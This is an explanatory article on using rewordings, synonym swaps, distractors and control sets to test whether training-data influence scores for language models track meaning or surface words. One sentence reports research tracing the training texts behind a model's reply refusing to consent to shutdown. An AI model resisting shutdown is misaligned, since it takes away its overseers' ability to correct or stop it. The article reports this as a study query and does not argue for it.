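# Paraphrase and word-substitution tests of training-data influence on language models

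## What training-data influence is and what rewording can test

Training data attribution means scoring the texts in a language model's training set by how much each contributed to something the model does. Researchers use the scores to trace errors and curate data, and some hope to use them to pay the people who wrote the data. The scores can be hard to interpret because two texts can resemble each other in several ways at once. Suppose a model reads the review "The film was dull, and I left before the end" and labels it negative. It may have learned this from other reviews whose writers disliked a film, whatever words they used, or from texts that contain the word "dull", including some about knives and headaches. A list of high-scoring training texts will often fit both explanations, because people who dislike films tend to call them dull.

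Rewording can distinguish the two accounts. A researcher either changes a text's words while keeping its meaning, or changes its meaning while keeping most of its words, and then checks how the score changes. The query is the text whose training sources the researcher seeks, here the review together with its label.

### Influence and its estimate

The influence of a training example on a query is the effect of removing the example and training the model again. If the retrained model has a higher loss on the query, meaning that it gives the observed output a lower probability, then the example supported the behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call this the leave-one-out effect and point out that computing it directly takes one retraining per example. The training set that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing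 for Large Language Model Pretraining* held 365 million examples, so nobody is going to do that. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model:

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here z is the training example, q the query and L the loss. The rightmost term, the gradient of the loss on z, describes how z pushes on the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives the resulting shift in the parameters. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other training examples constrain the parameters, so a single example shifts them very little. The gradient of the loss on q then converts the shift into a change in the query's loss.

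The derivation gives training example z an adjustable weight. Each of the n training examples starts with weight 1/n, so lowering the weight of z by 1/n removes it. At the minimum of the training loss, the weighted gradients of the examples sum to zero. After a small change in the weight of z, the parameters must move until the gradients sum to zero again, and the inverse Hessian gives that movement to first order. The estimated effect of removing z includes a factor of 1/n, which researchers usually drop because it is the same for every example.

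In this form, a positive score means that z helped, because removing it would raise the loss on the query. Much of the literature adds a minus sign because Koh and Liang, who brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017, measured the effect of giving an example more weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that under this convention a positive score marks a harmful example and a negative score a helpful one. Code libraries may use different conventions, so it is best to check the sign before comparing their scores.

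An invented model has two weights. The first ties the word "dull" to the negative label, and the second ties any unfavourable judgement to that label, however it is worded. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, the score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the training text's gradient. Raising either weight lowers the loss on the query, whose gradient is (−2, −1). A training text about a dull ache in the knee has gradient (−3, 0), and a review that calls a film tedious has gradient (0, −2). The knee text scores (−2)(−3) + (−1)(0) = 6, and the review scores (−2)(0) + (−1)(−2) = 2. Rewording the query as "The movie bored me, so I walked out early" changes its gradient to, say, (0, −1). The knee text's score then drops to 0, while the review's stays at 2.

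The Hessian can also reverse the order of the two scores, as the rewording did. If the loss has a curvature of 9 along the "dull" weight and 1 along the other, then with the original query the knee example's score falls from 6 to about 0.67, while the review's stays at 2.

No one can compute this matrix exactly for a large model. With p parameters it has p² entries, and Zhu and Cangelosi put the cost of inverting it at the order of p³ operations; a billion parameters would mean 10¹⁸ entries. The inverse may not even exist, since developers stop training before the loss reaches a true minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, a relative of the Hessian whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant along its diagonal (damping) to make it invertible. Four approximations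 recur:

- Plain gradient similarity sets the Hessian to the identity, as in the knee example.
- TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, compresses the gradients by random projection and corrects them with a matrix of their own second moments, partly computed from the queries, so that components common to a whole task, such as its prompt template, count for less.
- K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.
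- EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC and fits the curvature along each of them afresh.

The results depend on which method is used. When Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these methods on GPT-2-type models, K-FAC did best at finding the training sentences behind four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity came last throughout. They also scaled every gradient to unit length, as TrackStar does, to stop texts with unusually large gradients from topping every list. As a side effect, 22% of the top ten texts for facts on their Wikipedia model were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date. A rewording that only shortens a text could therefore raise its score.

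Even with a perfect inverse, the formula would not match the definition. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. They say the estimate instead approximates the response to one example's extra weight when the parameters and outputs have to stay close to where training left them. Two retraining runs on the same data can also differ by chance alone. This variation is the noise floor, and a change in influence smaller than it is not meaningful.

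### Features

At each layer, a language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, from a text. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that responds to a recognisable property of the text. If v is the direction and a(x) is the activation for a text x, the feature's value is the dot product v · a(x). A sparse autoencoder latent can replace a hand-picked direction. It is one of the many rarely active units in a small network trained to reconstruct the activations.

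Sentiment is a convenient example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fed small models film reviews built from one template, filled with either favourable or unfavourable words. They defined the sentiment direction as the difference between the average activation at the favourable adjectives and the average at the unfavourable ones. Projecting any other word's activation onto this direction gives that word's sentiment value. Four other methods produced similar directions. When the researchers deleted the direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy in classifying real film reviews, which shows that the model uses it. But the direction captures only part of sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, held the described event fixed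 and varied polarity, tone and audience. One direction was common to all the conditions, but it accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference between a positive text and its negative counterpart.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) measure how training examples influence a feature. They replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the feature's value, so training examples that move the feature score highly. They do this because, they argue, scoring against a single query favours texts that share its words, a concern that applies directly to the film review.

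### What word-matching alone would find

BM25, a search formula, takes less compute than any of these methods. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query. A rare shared word adds more to the score than a common one, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long texts are scored lower. BM25 ignores word order and doesn't use the language model, so it would return the same list for a model that had never trained on any of the texts. It is the baseline for attribution methods because it shows what a ranking based only on shared words looks like.

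BM25 is a very strong baseline. Chang and colleagues found that it beat TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a given fact. TrackStar did better on a different measure, how much the probability of the correct answer rose after one further training step on a retrieved text. So the passages that state a fact are not necessarily the ones that influence the model most.

Whether gradient-based scores also reflect shared wording seems to depend on the size of the model. Grosse and colleagues searched for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts all shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the reply and were about survival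 and loneliness. This comparison rests on one query and on reading the texts by eye, and the search covered only a fraction of the training data.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods across seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. BM25 often matched texts on repeated instruction templates, while gradient-based methods more often grouped texts by structure or by the kind of answer they called for. They also used one method's scores to predict which of two training texts another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods of the same family. A rewording result for BM25 or for text embeddings is therefore weak evidence of how an influence function would behave.

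### Both halves of the test

Take the review again, with two altered versions:

- original: "The film was dull, and I left before the end."
- rewording: "The movie bored me, so I walked out early."
- distractor: "The film was never dull, and I left only at the end."

The rewording keeps two of the original's nine different words, "the" and "I". The distractor, a control text that shares most words with the original but means something different, keeps eight. If a score depends on meaning, it should stay about the same for the rewording and change for the distractor. BM25 scores word overlap, so its score changes for the rewording and stays about the same for the distractor.

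The test needs both the rewording and the distractor. A score that depended only on a text's length, or on its being a film review, would hold steady under rewording and seem to measure meaning, but it would also hold steady for the distractor, when it should change. A score that was tied to the exact string, or was mostly noise, would change for the distractor as it should, but it would also change under rewording, when it shouldn't. Search software normally discards very common words, but Sindlinger and colleagues had to keep them when running BM25 on such pairs, because some of the paired sentences differed only in a word such as a negation and would otherwise have looked identical.

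### Where the wording changes

Researchers can apply the test at four places, and a result at one of them does not carry over to the others.

| Text that changes | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The training example under scoring | Model and query | Does the example's score depend on its meaning or on its words? |
| The query | Model and training set | Does the same request in other words lead back to the same examples? |
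| The text given to a feature | Model and feature | Does the feature respond to the property or to particular words? |
| The data used for retraining | Training procedure and test queries | Does the behaviour depend on how the training data put things? |

A reworded training example is usually a text that the model never trained on. The formula still applies because, as Grosse and colleagues note, adding an example and removing it have equal and opposite effects to first order. But the model has already fitted the original, so the original's gradient may be smaller for that reason alone. If the query is reworded, the model may respond differently, and the new ranking then concerns a different behaviour. Rewording the input to a feature involves no training text, so it cannot show where the feature came from. Only retraining changes what the model learned from, and it requires at least one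 more training run.

Stability under rewording is not itself evidence that any training example caused the behaviour. An ordinary text-embedding model would place unfavourable film reviews close to the query however it was phrased, even if the language model had never seen those reviews. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a method that retrieves the training texts a model represents as similar to its own output. The paper does not claim that these texts influenced the output, because that would require approximating what retraining would do.

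Influence functions are meant to estimate that counterfactual, but their scores still need checking. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a high score may come from some other feature the training text happens to share with the query. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top ten texts K-FAC retrieved for their Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Most paraphrases of a question about Paris keep the word "Paris", so a sentence that names the city but has nothing to do with France could keep its high rank for all of them.

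## How to write reworded texts and the controls they need

A useful rewording changes the words that might explain the result, such as "Paris" in the last example, and as little else as possible. Every method also has side effects. It may change the text's length, fluency or formality, how common its words are, or how the model splits it into tokens (words and word fragments). The methods below are ordered from the weakest change to the strongest.

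### Misspelling and inflection

A misspelling changes a sentence little for a human reader but can change it a lot for a model, because a misspelt word is rare and usually breaks into several tokens. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) misspelt words in film-review sentences, turning "astounding" into "astoumding", and compared the results with the originals using sentence embeddings, vectors meant to place texts of similar meaning close together. By that measure, misspelling changed the meaning of 8.5% of the sentences, synonym substitution 5.6% and inflection 1.3%. Most readers would still recognise "astoumding", so the 8.5% probably reflects how the embeddings handle odd spellings more than any loss of meaning. Misspelling is the right choice for testing whether a result depends on one exact string.

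Inflection swaps a word for another form of itself. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports a classifier that labelled the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but positive when "film" became "films". The stem and the number of words stay the same, but the grammar often breaks, and a new tense or number can change what the sentence claims. Inflection is useful for testing whether a model depends on a word's form, as long as the rest of the sentence agrees with the new form. BM25 counts "film" and "films" as different words unless the software first reduces words to their stems.

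### Synonym substitution

Synonym substitution replaces chosen words but keeps the sentence structure and usually the word count. It is the most direct way to separate a word from its meaning. The new word may still differ in frequency, register or connotation, and the source of the synonyms matters a lot.

WordNet, a database of English, groups words into synonym sets, one for each sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means expressing a good opinion, so "commend" fits and "urge", a synonym in another sense, does not. Software that ignores senses may pick either. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 swaps that one such program had made in news texts. It found that 20.2% fitted the sense of the original word and 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. Atmakuri and colleagues' substitutions similarly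 turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes" by treating "last" as a verb.

Substitutes can also come from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, by taking a word's nearest neighbours. Chiang and Lee took 30 neighbours per word from embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. A masked language model such as BERT, which predicts a hidden word from its context, produced an average of 0.08 right-sense synonyms per 30 candidates and almost as many antonyms (0.06). The model isn't given the word being replaced, so "delightful" and "dull" fit the gap in "The film was ___" equally well. These counts somewhat understate the number of good replacements, because they leave out any that WordNet doesn't list. Atmakuri and colleagues found that adjusted embeddings gave suitable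 words for most of their sentences.

A prompted language model uses the whole sentence as context and does much better. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, had Gemini 3 Flash reword household instructions for software agents, so that a "book" became a "novel" and a "sidetable" an "end table". People checked 328 of the reworded instructions and found that 97.3% kept the meaning. All nine failures came from replaced words, such as "saucepan" for "pot" and "cackleberry" for "egg". Only about a third of the sample had synonyms in place of object names, so the failure rate among those was probably closer to 8%. Names of kitchen objects are easier to replace than words that express a judgement.

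The worst published failure rates come from attacks, which are programs that swap words until a classifier changes its answer. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well two attacks' swaps preserved meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' threshold of 4, and 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that 96 to 99% of attacks changed the meaning. The failure rates in *Double Perturbation* (2021) are lower, but they cover only sentiment. Annotators read the same sentiment after a synonym swap in 85% of original sentences and 71% of sentences the researchers had already altered.

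But an attack selects for swaps that change the meaning, because those swaps easily change the classifier's answer. When Morris and colleagues tightened the filters until people agreed, on average, that the swaps preserved the meaning, one attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A researcher who tries many rewordings and reports only the one that moves an influence score most would also be selecting for changes in meaning.

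Even a correct synonym may produce a misleading result if the model doesn't know the word. Kim and colleagues tested for this by giving models the full list of objects and asking which one each synonym meant. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models answered correctly nearly 80% of the time, yet typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks when the instructions used synonyms. Missing vocabulary therefore explained little of the failure. Asking the tested model what a substituted word means is an easy check to run before measuring influence.

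### Restructuring

Restructuring keeps the content words and changes the grammar or the order. Liu and Penn (2025), in *Similarity, Transformation and the Newly Found Invariance of Influence Functions*, had ChatGPT restructure simple factual sentences and then checked the results by hand. From "Alexander conquered Persia" they obtained, among others:

- the passive, "Persia was conquered by Alexander"
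- a cleft, "It was Persia that Alexander conquered"
- a topicalised form, "Persia, Alexander conquered".

The passive and the cleft add short grammatical words. The cleft also presupposes that Alexander conquered something, and the topicalised form is rare in written English. Restructuring usually preserves the meaning, and the audit by Kim and colleagues found no failures caused by it. But because restructuring keeps nearly all the words, it cannot show whether a result depends on them. It is the method to use for questions about word order. Some sentences don't allow every form. For example, "The film was dull" has no passive because its verb has no object.

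### Full paraphrase and translation

A full paraphrase changes both words and structure but keeps the meaning. It gives the strongest test of dependence on wording, but it is hard to tell which alteration caused a change in the result. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite questions without changing their "meaning, intent, or sentiment". To vary the rewrites, they added one randomly chosen instruction, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive. They discarded any candidate whose word overlap with the original was 80% or more of the shorter text. For some rewordings, they also asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or supportive. This is risky in research on sentiment because Du and colleagues found that a model's representation of sentiment varies with tone and audience.

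Models also refuse to paraphrase some texts. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini declined to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because of explicit language. That is a tiny share, but in a collection of film reviews refusals could remove the angriest texts first, so it is worth recording which texts the model refused.

Translating a text into another language and back produces a paraphrase without instructions on how to reword it. The researcher chooses the intermediate language but not which words change. Translating through a closely related language may leave the sentence almost unchanged, while using a distant one changes more and risks losing more of the meaning. Translation also tends to replace idioms with plainer wording. The method suits large collections, and it is a useful second source when all the other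 rewordings come from a single language model, since those may share the model's typical phrasing.

### Checking that the meaning survived

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) treats two texts as paraphrases if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. Whether two texts meet this definition can depend on the reader's background knowledge. "The film won the Palme d'Or" and "The film won the top prize at Cannes" entail each other only for a reader who knows what the Palme d'Or is.

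A researcher can apply the definition automatically by running an entailment classifier in both directions. Faghih and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75 in each. Pairs that pass are usually paraphrases, but the check also rejects many good paraphrases. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a collection of pairs that annotators labeled for both paraphrase and entailment. There, 94% of the pairs with entailment in both directions were paraphrases. Of all the paraphrases, 64% had entailment in both directions, 28% in only one and 8% in neither.

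Rewordings are often rejected because they add detail. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short correct answers with long ones, such as "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that also gave the year of *The Origin of Species*. An entailment classifier gave 1,000 such pairs an average score of only 0.291. A strict threshold therefore tends to keep rewordings that are close to the original in length and content. Running the classifier twice also adds a second chance of error. In *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022), accuracy was 92.32% for single directions and 81.55% for the combined verdict, but the two figures come from different test data.

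Many researchers now ask a language model to judge the pair instead. Faghih and colleagues used such a judge alongside the entailment check, and people agreed with the pipeline on 92 to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. The same model wrote and judged their paraphrases, but their findings held when they also required a second model's approval, which raised agreement with people on one set of mathematics problems from 92.4% to about 97.7%. Without human ratings, a judge's approval is weaker evidence. The judge in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) scored all 50 reworded parameter descriptions above 2 out of 5, although the paper mentions "standard deviation" turning into "variance measure", which is a different quantity. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that judges often accepted long, abstract rewrites that read like riddles.

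*SPARTA* filtered out distant paraphrases by embedding similarity, which works for riddles but cannot confirm that the meaning is the same. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms left a sentence's embedding about as close to the original as replacing them with synonyms. Similarity stayed roughly above 0.80 even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in recent embedding models, especially when only an attribute or a relation had changed. A filter based on embedding similarity would therefore accept many distractors as rewordings.

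Human rating is still the standard for checking reworded texts, and the wording of the question matters. Morris and colleagues advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words. They ask instead whether the changes preserve the meaning. Kim and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair independently, before any results from the agents existed and without telling them which answer would favour the benchmark. The pass rate depended on how the votes were combined. All three annotators approved 88.1% of pairs, and at least two approved 98.8%. Kim and colleagues arrived at their figure of 97.3% by examining the split votes one by one.

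Fluency needs a check of its own, because a model may react to awkward phrasing rather than to new words. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. High perplexity means the model assigned the text's tokens low probabilities. A different model from the one under test should compute perplexity, because the tested model's loss on a text also produces the gradient in the influence score. Filtering by that loss would therefore select texts on something closely related to the result. Rare words also raise perplexity, so the rewordings should be compared with the distractors. If one group is clearly less fluent, the experiment cannot separate the effect of fluency from the effect of meaning.

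A grammar checker alone is not enough to check reworded texts, because it can miss most of the errors. Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors per sentence into 1,039 sentences, but a popular checker reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. Morris and colleagues had used the same checker to reduce the errors it detected in their filtered texts to zero, yet Chiang and Lee found that those texts still often contained wrong verb forms.

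### Preserving sentiment

Two texts can state the same facts but express different attitudes. An entailment classifier could accept "The hotel was cheap" and "The hotel was inexpensive" as a pair because both may describe the same price, but "cheap" often suggests poor quality. Morris and colleagues found an attack that had turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Replacing "romantic" with "sappy" stays close to the subject but turns the praise into a complaint. In a sentiment experiment, such a text is a distractor with the wrong label.

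A change in intensity is easier to miss. "Awful" entails "poor" but not the reverse, so checking entailment in both directions may catch the change. It is safer to have people rate the sentiment of each text on a numerical scale without seeing the original, and to keep only the rewordings whose ratings are close to the original's. Otherwise a score may drop because the reworded review is milder, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the drop to the change of words.

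Negation causes trouble because it introduces words with the opposite meaning. A paraphraser may turn "dull" into "not interesting", which adds a favourable word to an unfavourable review. In one of Atmakuri and colleagues' examples, a classifier correctly labelled "I am not unhappy" positive, but the method used to explain its decision gave "not" very little weight. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* instructed the paraphrasing model to avoid negations. This rule is sensible for rewordings, and it leaves negation available for distractors.

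There is no clean way to paraphrase irony. "Just what I needed, another three-hour film about a lighthouse" is unfavourable only if the reader recognises the irony. Paraphrasing it literally produces a claim that the writer needed the film, which reverses the judgement, while paraphrasing what the writer meant keeps the judgement but loses the irony. Ironic texts are best left out of the main test and studied separately.

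### The control set

A single rewording is not enough, because its own peculiarities may decide the result. Faghih and colleagues kept the meaning fixed and removed randomness from the models' answers, and still found conflicting answers in up to 47% of their sets of paraphrases. The minimum set for an influence score or a feature has five parts:

- the original
- several rewordings, preferably from different methods
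- a distractor, and ideally a second one that doesn't rely on negation
- a version without the decisive content, which shows how much of the result the remaining words produce
- an unrelated text of the same length, which shows what the system returns for any such text.

The version without the decisive content should still be a grammatical sentence. Deleting "dull" and "far too long" from a review would leave "The film was and", and the result would combine the effect of losing the judgement with the effect of broken grammar.

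The set for "The film was dull and far too long" could look like this. The overlap column counts how many of the original's eight words each text keeps. The last two columns compare each text's expected result with the original's.

| Text | Role | Overlap | If the result depends on meaning | If it depends on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was dull and far too long. | Original | 8 of 8 | Reference | Reference |
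| The movie was tedious and much too lengthy. | Synonym substitution | 4 of 8 | About the same | Clearly weaker |
| The film was far too long, and it was dull. | Restructuring | 8 of 8 | About the same | About the same |
| This movie bored me and should have ended much sooner. | Full paraphrase | 1 of 8 | About the same | Close to the unrelated text |
| The film was never dull and not too long. | Distractor with negation | 7 of 8 | Much weaker or reversed | Nearly the same |
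| After a long and far too dull day, the film was bliss. | Distractor without negation | 8 of 8 | Much weaker or reversed | About the same |
| The film was French and two hours long. | Decisive content removed | 5 of 8 | Much weaker | Somewhat weaker |
| My sister keeps two goats behind the barn. | Unrelated text | 1 of 8 | Baseline | Baseline |

Two comparisons in the table hold word overlap constant. The restructured review and the sentence about bliss both keep all eight words but give opposite verdicts on the film. The full paraphrase and the sentence about goats each keep one common word, but only the paraphrase is related to the review. A system that counts shared words cannot separate the texts in either pair, except through small effects of length. If only the distractor with "never" and "not" scores like the original, the system may follow meaning in general but handle negation badly.

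The rewordings also have weaknesses. "Tedious" may be slightly stronger than "dull", and "lengthy" is more formal than "long". "This movie bored me" reports a viewer's reaction, whereas the original describes the film. A strict entailment classifier might therefore reject the paraphrase, even though most people would accept it. The paraphrase has ten words and the sentence about bliss has twelve. If the attribution method is sensitive to length, the set also needs unrelated texts of ten and twelve words.

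To compare results across different originals, a researcher can put them on a common scale:

$$r(x)=\frac{s(x)-s(u)}{s(o)-s(u)}$$

Here s is the measured score, o the original, u the unrelated text and x the text under test. The ratio is 1 for the original and 0 for the unrelated text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original scores 12 and the unrelated text about goats scores 2. If the full paraphrase scores 10 and the sentence about bliss scores 3, their ratios are 0.8 and 0.1, which we would expect if the system depends on meaning. If the two scores were swapped, the system would depend mostly on words. The ratio is meaningless when the scores of the original and the unrelated text differ by less than the noise floor, because the system has not responded to the review.

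## Rewording a training example and measuring its influence again

Such a control set is simplest to apply to a training example. The researcher writes variants of one training text and computes an influence score for each, keeping the model and the query fixed. This takes no retraining, because the score estimates how adding the variant to the training data would change the query's loss.

It also takes little computing. In the influence formula, the query's gradient and the inverse Hessian don't depend on the training text, so the researcher multiplies them once and keeps the result. Each variant then costs one gradient and one dot product. The steps are:

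1. Choose the query and decide which of its words count. Usually only the completion does, because the aim is to explain what the model produced.
2. Write several variants of each kind in the control set. Keep their lengths close.
3. Score all of them with the same approximation to the Hessian and the same damping.
4. Compare the groups, and disregard differences smaller than the noise floor.

It helps to know how a score divides among the words of a text. A model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the tokens, so the score is a sum as well:

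$$I(z,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_t(z),\qquad \ell_t(z)=-\log p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t given the tokens before it, so a later token cannot affect an earlier term. If a researcher cuts off the end of a text, the terms for the remaining tokens stay the same, and the change in the score equals the contribution of the missing part. This holds only for raw scores, because methods that average the loss over tokens or scale each gradient to unit length also rescale the whole sum.

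### Two invented facts

The experiment that set the pattern for this test comes from *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023). The researchers first searched for the training texts that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after the prompt "The first President of the United States was". The top texts contained both a phrase like the prompt and the name, and the phrase consistently came first. In the larger models, the phrasing varied a lot but the order didn't. The researchers noted that this order might simply be more common in the training data, so they wrote their own variants to rule that out.

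The experiment used two invented facts, so that the model would have to learn a new association. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". The other described an imaginary substance, Gleem, as a compound of hydrogenium and oxium. Only the end of each sentence, such as Pfaff's name, counted as the completion. The variants fell into six groups. The examples in the first, third and fourth rows below are illustrative.

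| Group | Example | Influence on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same order | The man who first held the presidency of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. | About as high as for an exact repeat |
| Completion removed | The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | The first poet of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. | Lower |
| Unrelated | My sister keeps two goats behind the barn. | Near zero |
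| Order reversed | Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia. | Much lower, but above zero |
| Order reversed, rest removed | Zorald Pfaff | The same as with the order reversed |

Shared words alone cannot explain this pattern. The rewordings kept their influence despite sharing fewer words with the query, while the texts with a changed meaning lost influence even though they still named Pfaff. BM25 ignores word order, so it would give the original and the reversed sentence the same score. Grosse reports results for three model sizes and says that the influences "hardly change" after rewording, so the influence score doesn't depend on one memorised sentence.

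Every rewording kept the answer, "Zorald Pfaff", because an invented name has no synonyms. The researchers changed only how the text described the office, so the experiment cannot show whether a training example keeps its influence when its completion is reworded. If the completion were a label such as "negative", a researcher could test this by replacing it with "unfavourable" in the training text.

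The last two groups in the table explain why a reversed sentence still has some influence. The name comes first in both texts, so its terms in the sum are identical. The two scores are also about equal, which means that "was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" contributes almost nothing. Nearly all the remaining influence comes from the name, and the model would learn nothing useful about who held the office. According to the paper's abstract, influence falls to near zero when the order changes, but that is accurate only after subtracting what the name contributes by itself.

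The name alone is therefore a better baseline for this comparison than an unrelated text. If we use it as u in the ratio r(x) from the previous section, the reversed sentence gets a ratio of about 0. The ratio would be clearly positive if we used the text about goats instead, which would suggest that the model had learned part of the fact.

Word order matters for the film review too. The query is a review followed by its label. A training text that opens with "Negative review:" and then gives the reasons has the opposite order, so it might get a low score even if its writer disliked the film just as much. A paraphrase that moves the verdict to the front could also lower the score, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the drop to the choice of words.

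### The same effect in translation

Grosse and colleagues found a similar pattern with a query made up of an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. English also came first in most of the 100 most influential texts. The researchers then swapped the languages in these texts. They report that this reduced the influence by at least an order of magnitude and that random noise might account for the remaining influence in some cases.

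The one example printed in full doesn't quite match the claim of a tenfold drop. On the model with 52 billion parameters, the text scored 0.116 with English first and 0.030 with Mandarin first, a drop by a factor of 3.9. The Mandarin sentences alone scored 0.020. Subtracting this leaves 0.096 for the original order and 0.010 for the reverse, a factor of 9.6. So the example supports a roughly tenfold drop in what pairing the two languages adds, but not in the score itself. Scores for other texts in the comparison may have fallen further.

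The subtraction is also less exact than it was for Zorald Pfaff. The text alternates between English and Mandarin over several pairs of sentences. After the swap, most of the Mandarin sentences still follow an English one, though not the one they translate. Some of the remaining 0.010 could come from this alternation.

### Why order might matter

Grosse and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on how a language model's layers process text. When the model reads "The first President of the United States was", the lower layers process these words first, and higher layers build more abstract representations from them. To predict "George Washington", the top layers have to produce specific tokens. Training on this sentence would therefore change how the lower layers represent the office and how the top layers produce the name.

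In the reversed sentence, the model reads the name and predicts the office. Training on it would change how the lower layers represent Washington and how the top layers produce "first President". The layers don't share weights, so a change in the lower layers doesn't directly alter the top ones. The model could learn to predict the office from the name without getting better at predicting the name from the office.

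Another of their results fits this account. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index", they computed influence separately for the lower, middle and upper thirds of the layers. With only the lower or upper layers, the top texts shared words with the completion. With the middle layers, the top text was about economic indicators more generally. The lower and upper layers seem to handle particular words, but this doesn't show that they cause the word-order effect. A more direct test would score "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" layer by layer and check whether the influence disappears mainly from the upper layers.

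The scores cover only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process every position in the text separately. They leave out the attention parameters, which control how information moves between positions, so they miss anything that training would teach the model about word order through attention.

Influence scores are only valid close to the final weights, so Grosse and colleagues caution that a model might still learn to use a fact in both directions during full training. They didn't retrain a model to test this, but *The Reversal Curse* (2023) later showed the same failure to reverse a fact in fine-tuning experiments.

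### Do the scores only match surface wording?

Later descriptions of influence functions often report only some of these findings. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work by Grosse and colleagues, describes word matches in the smallest model and thematic links in the largest, but doesn't mention word order. Kowal and colleagues, by contrast, write that influential examples are "often surface-level matches to the query". They cite earlier studies in which BM25 equalled or beat influence-based methods at finding facts, and in which the most influential texts shared many words with the input.

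Those studies searched existing collections of text, in which subject and wording usually go together. The Astrobia variants separate the two. Exact overlap does matter in some cases. When Grosse and colleagues used famous quotations as queries, the top texts contained the quotations themselves. For the invented facts, though, influence persisted when the part that matched the prompt was reworded, and fell when the meaning changed. It also fell when only the order changed, even though order is a surface property. New wording lowered the scores much less than a new order did.

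*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against pure word matching. The researchers trained models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between a subject and its verb. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it and compared the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences with random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

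The influential sentences had only 1.15 to 1.33 times the average BM25 score of the random ones, but they met structural conditions of the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. When the researchers retrained without the influential sentences, accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed the random ones.

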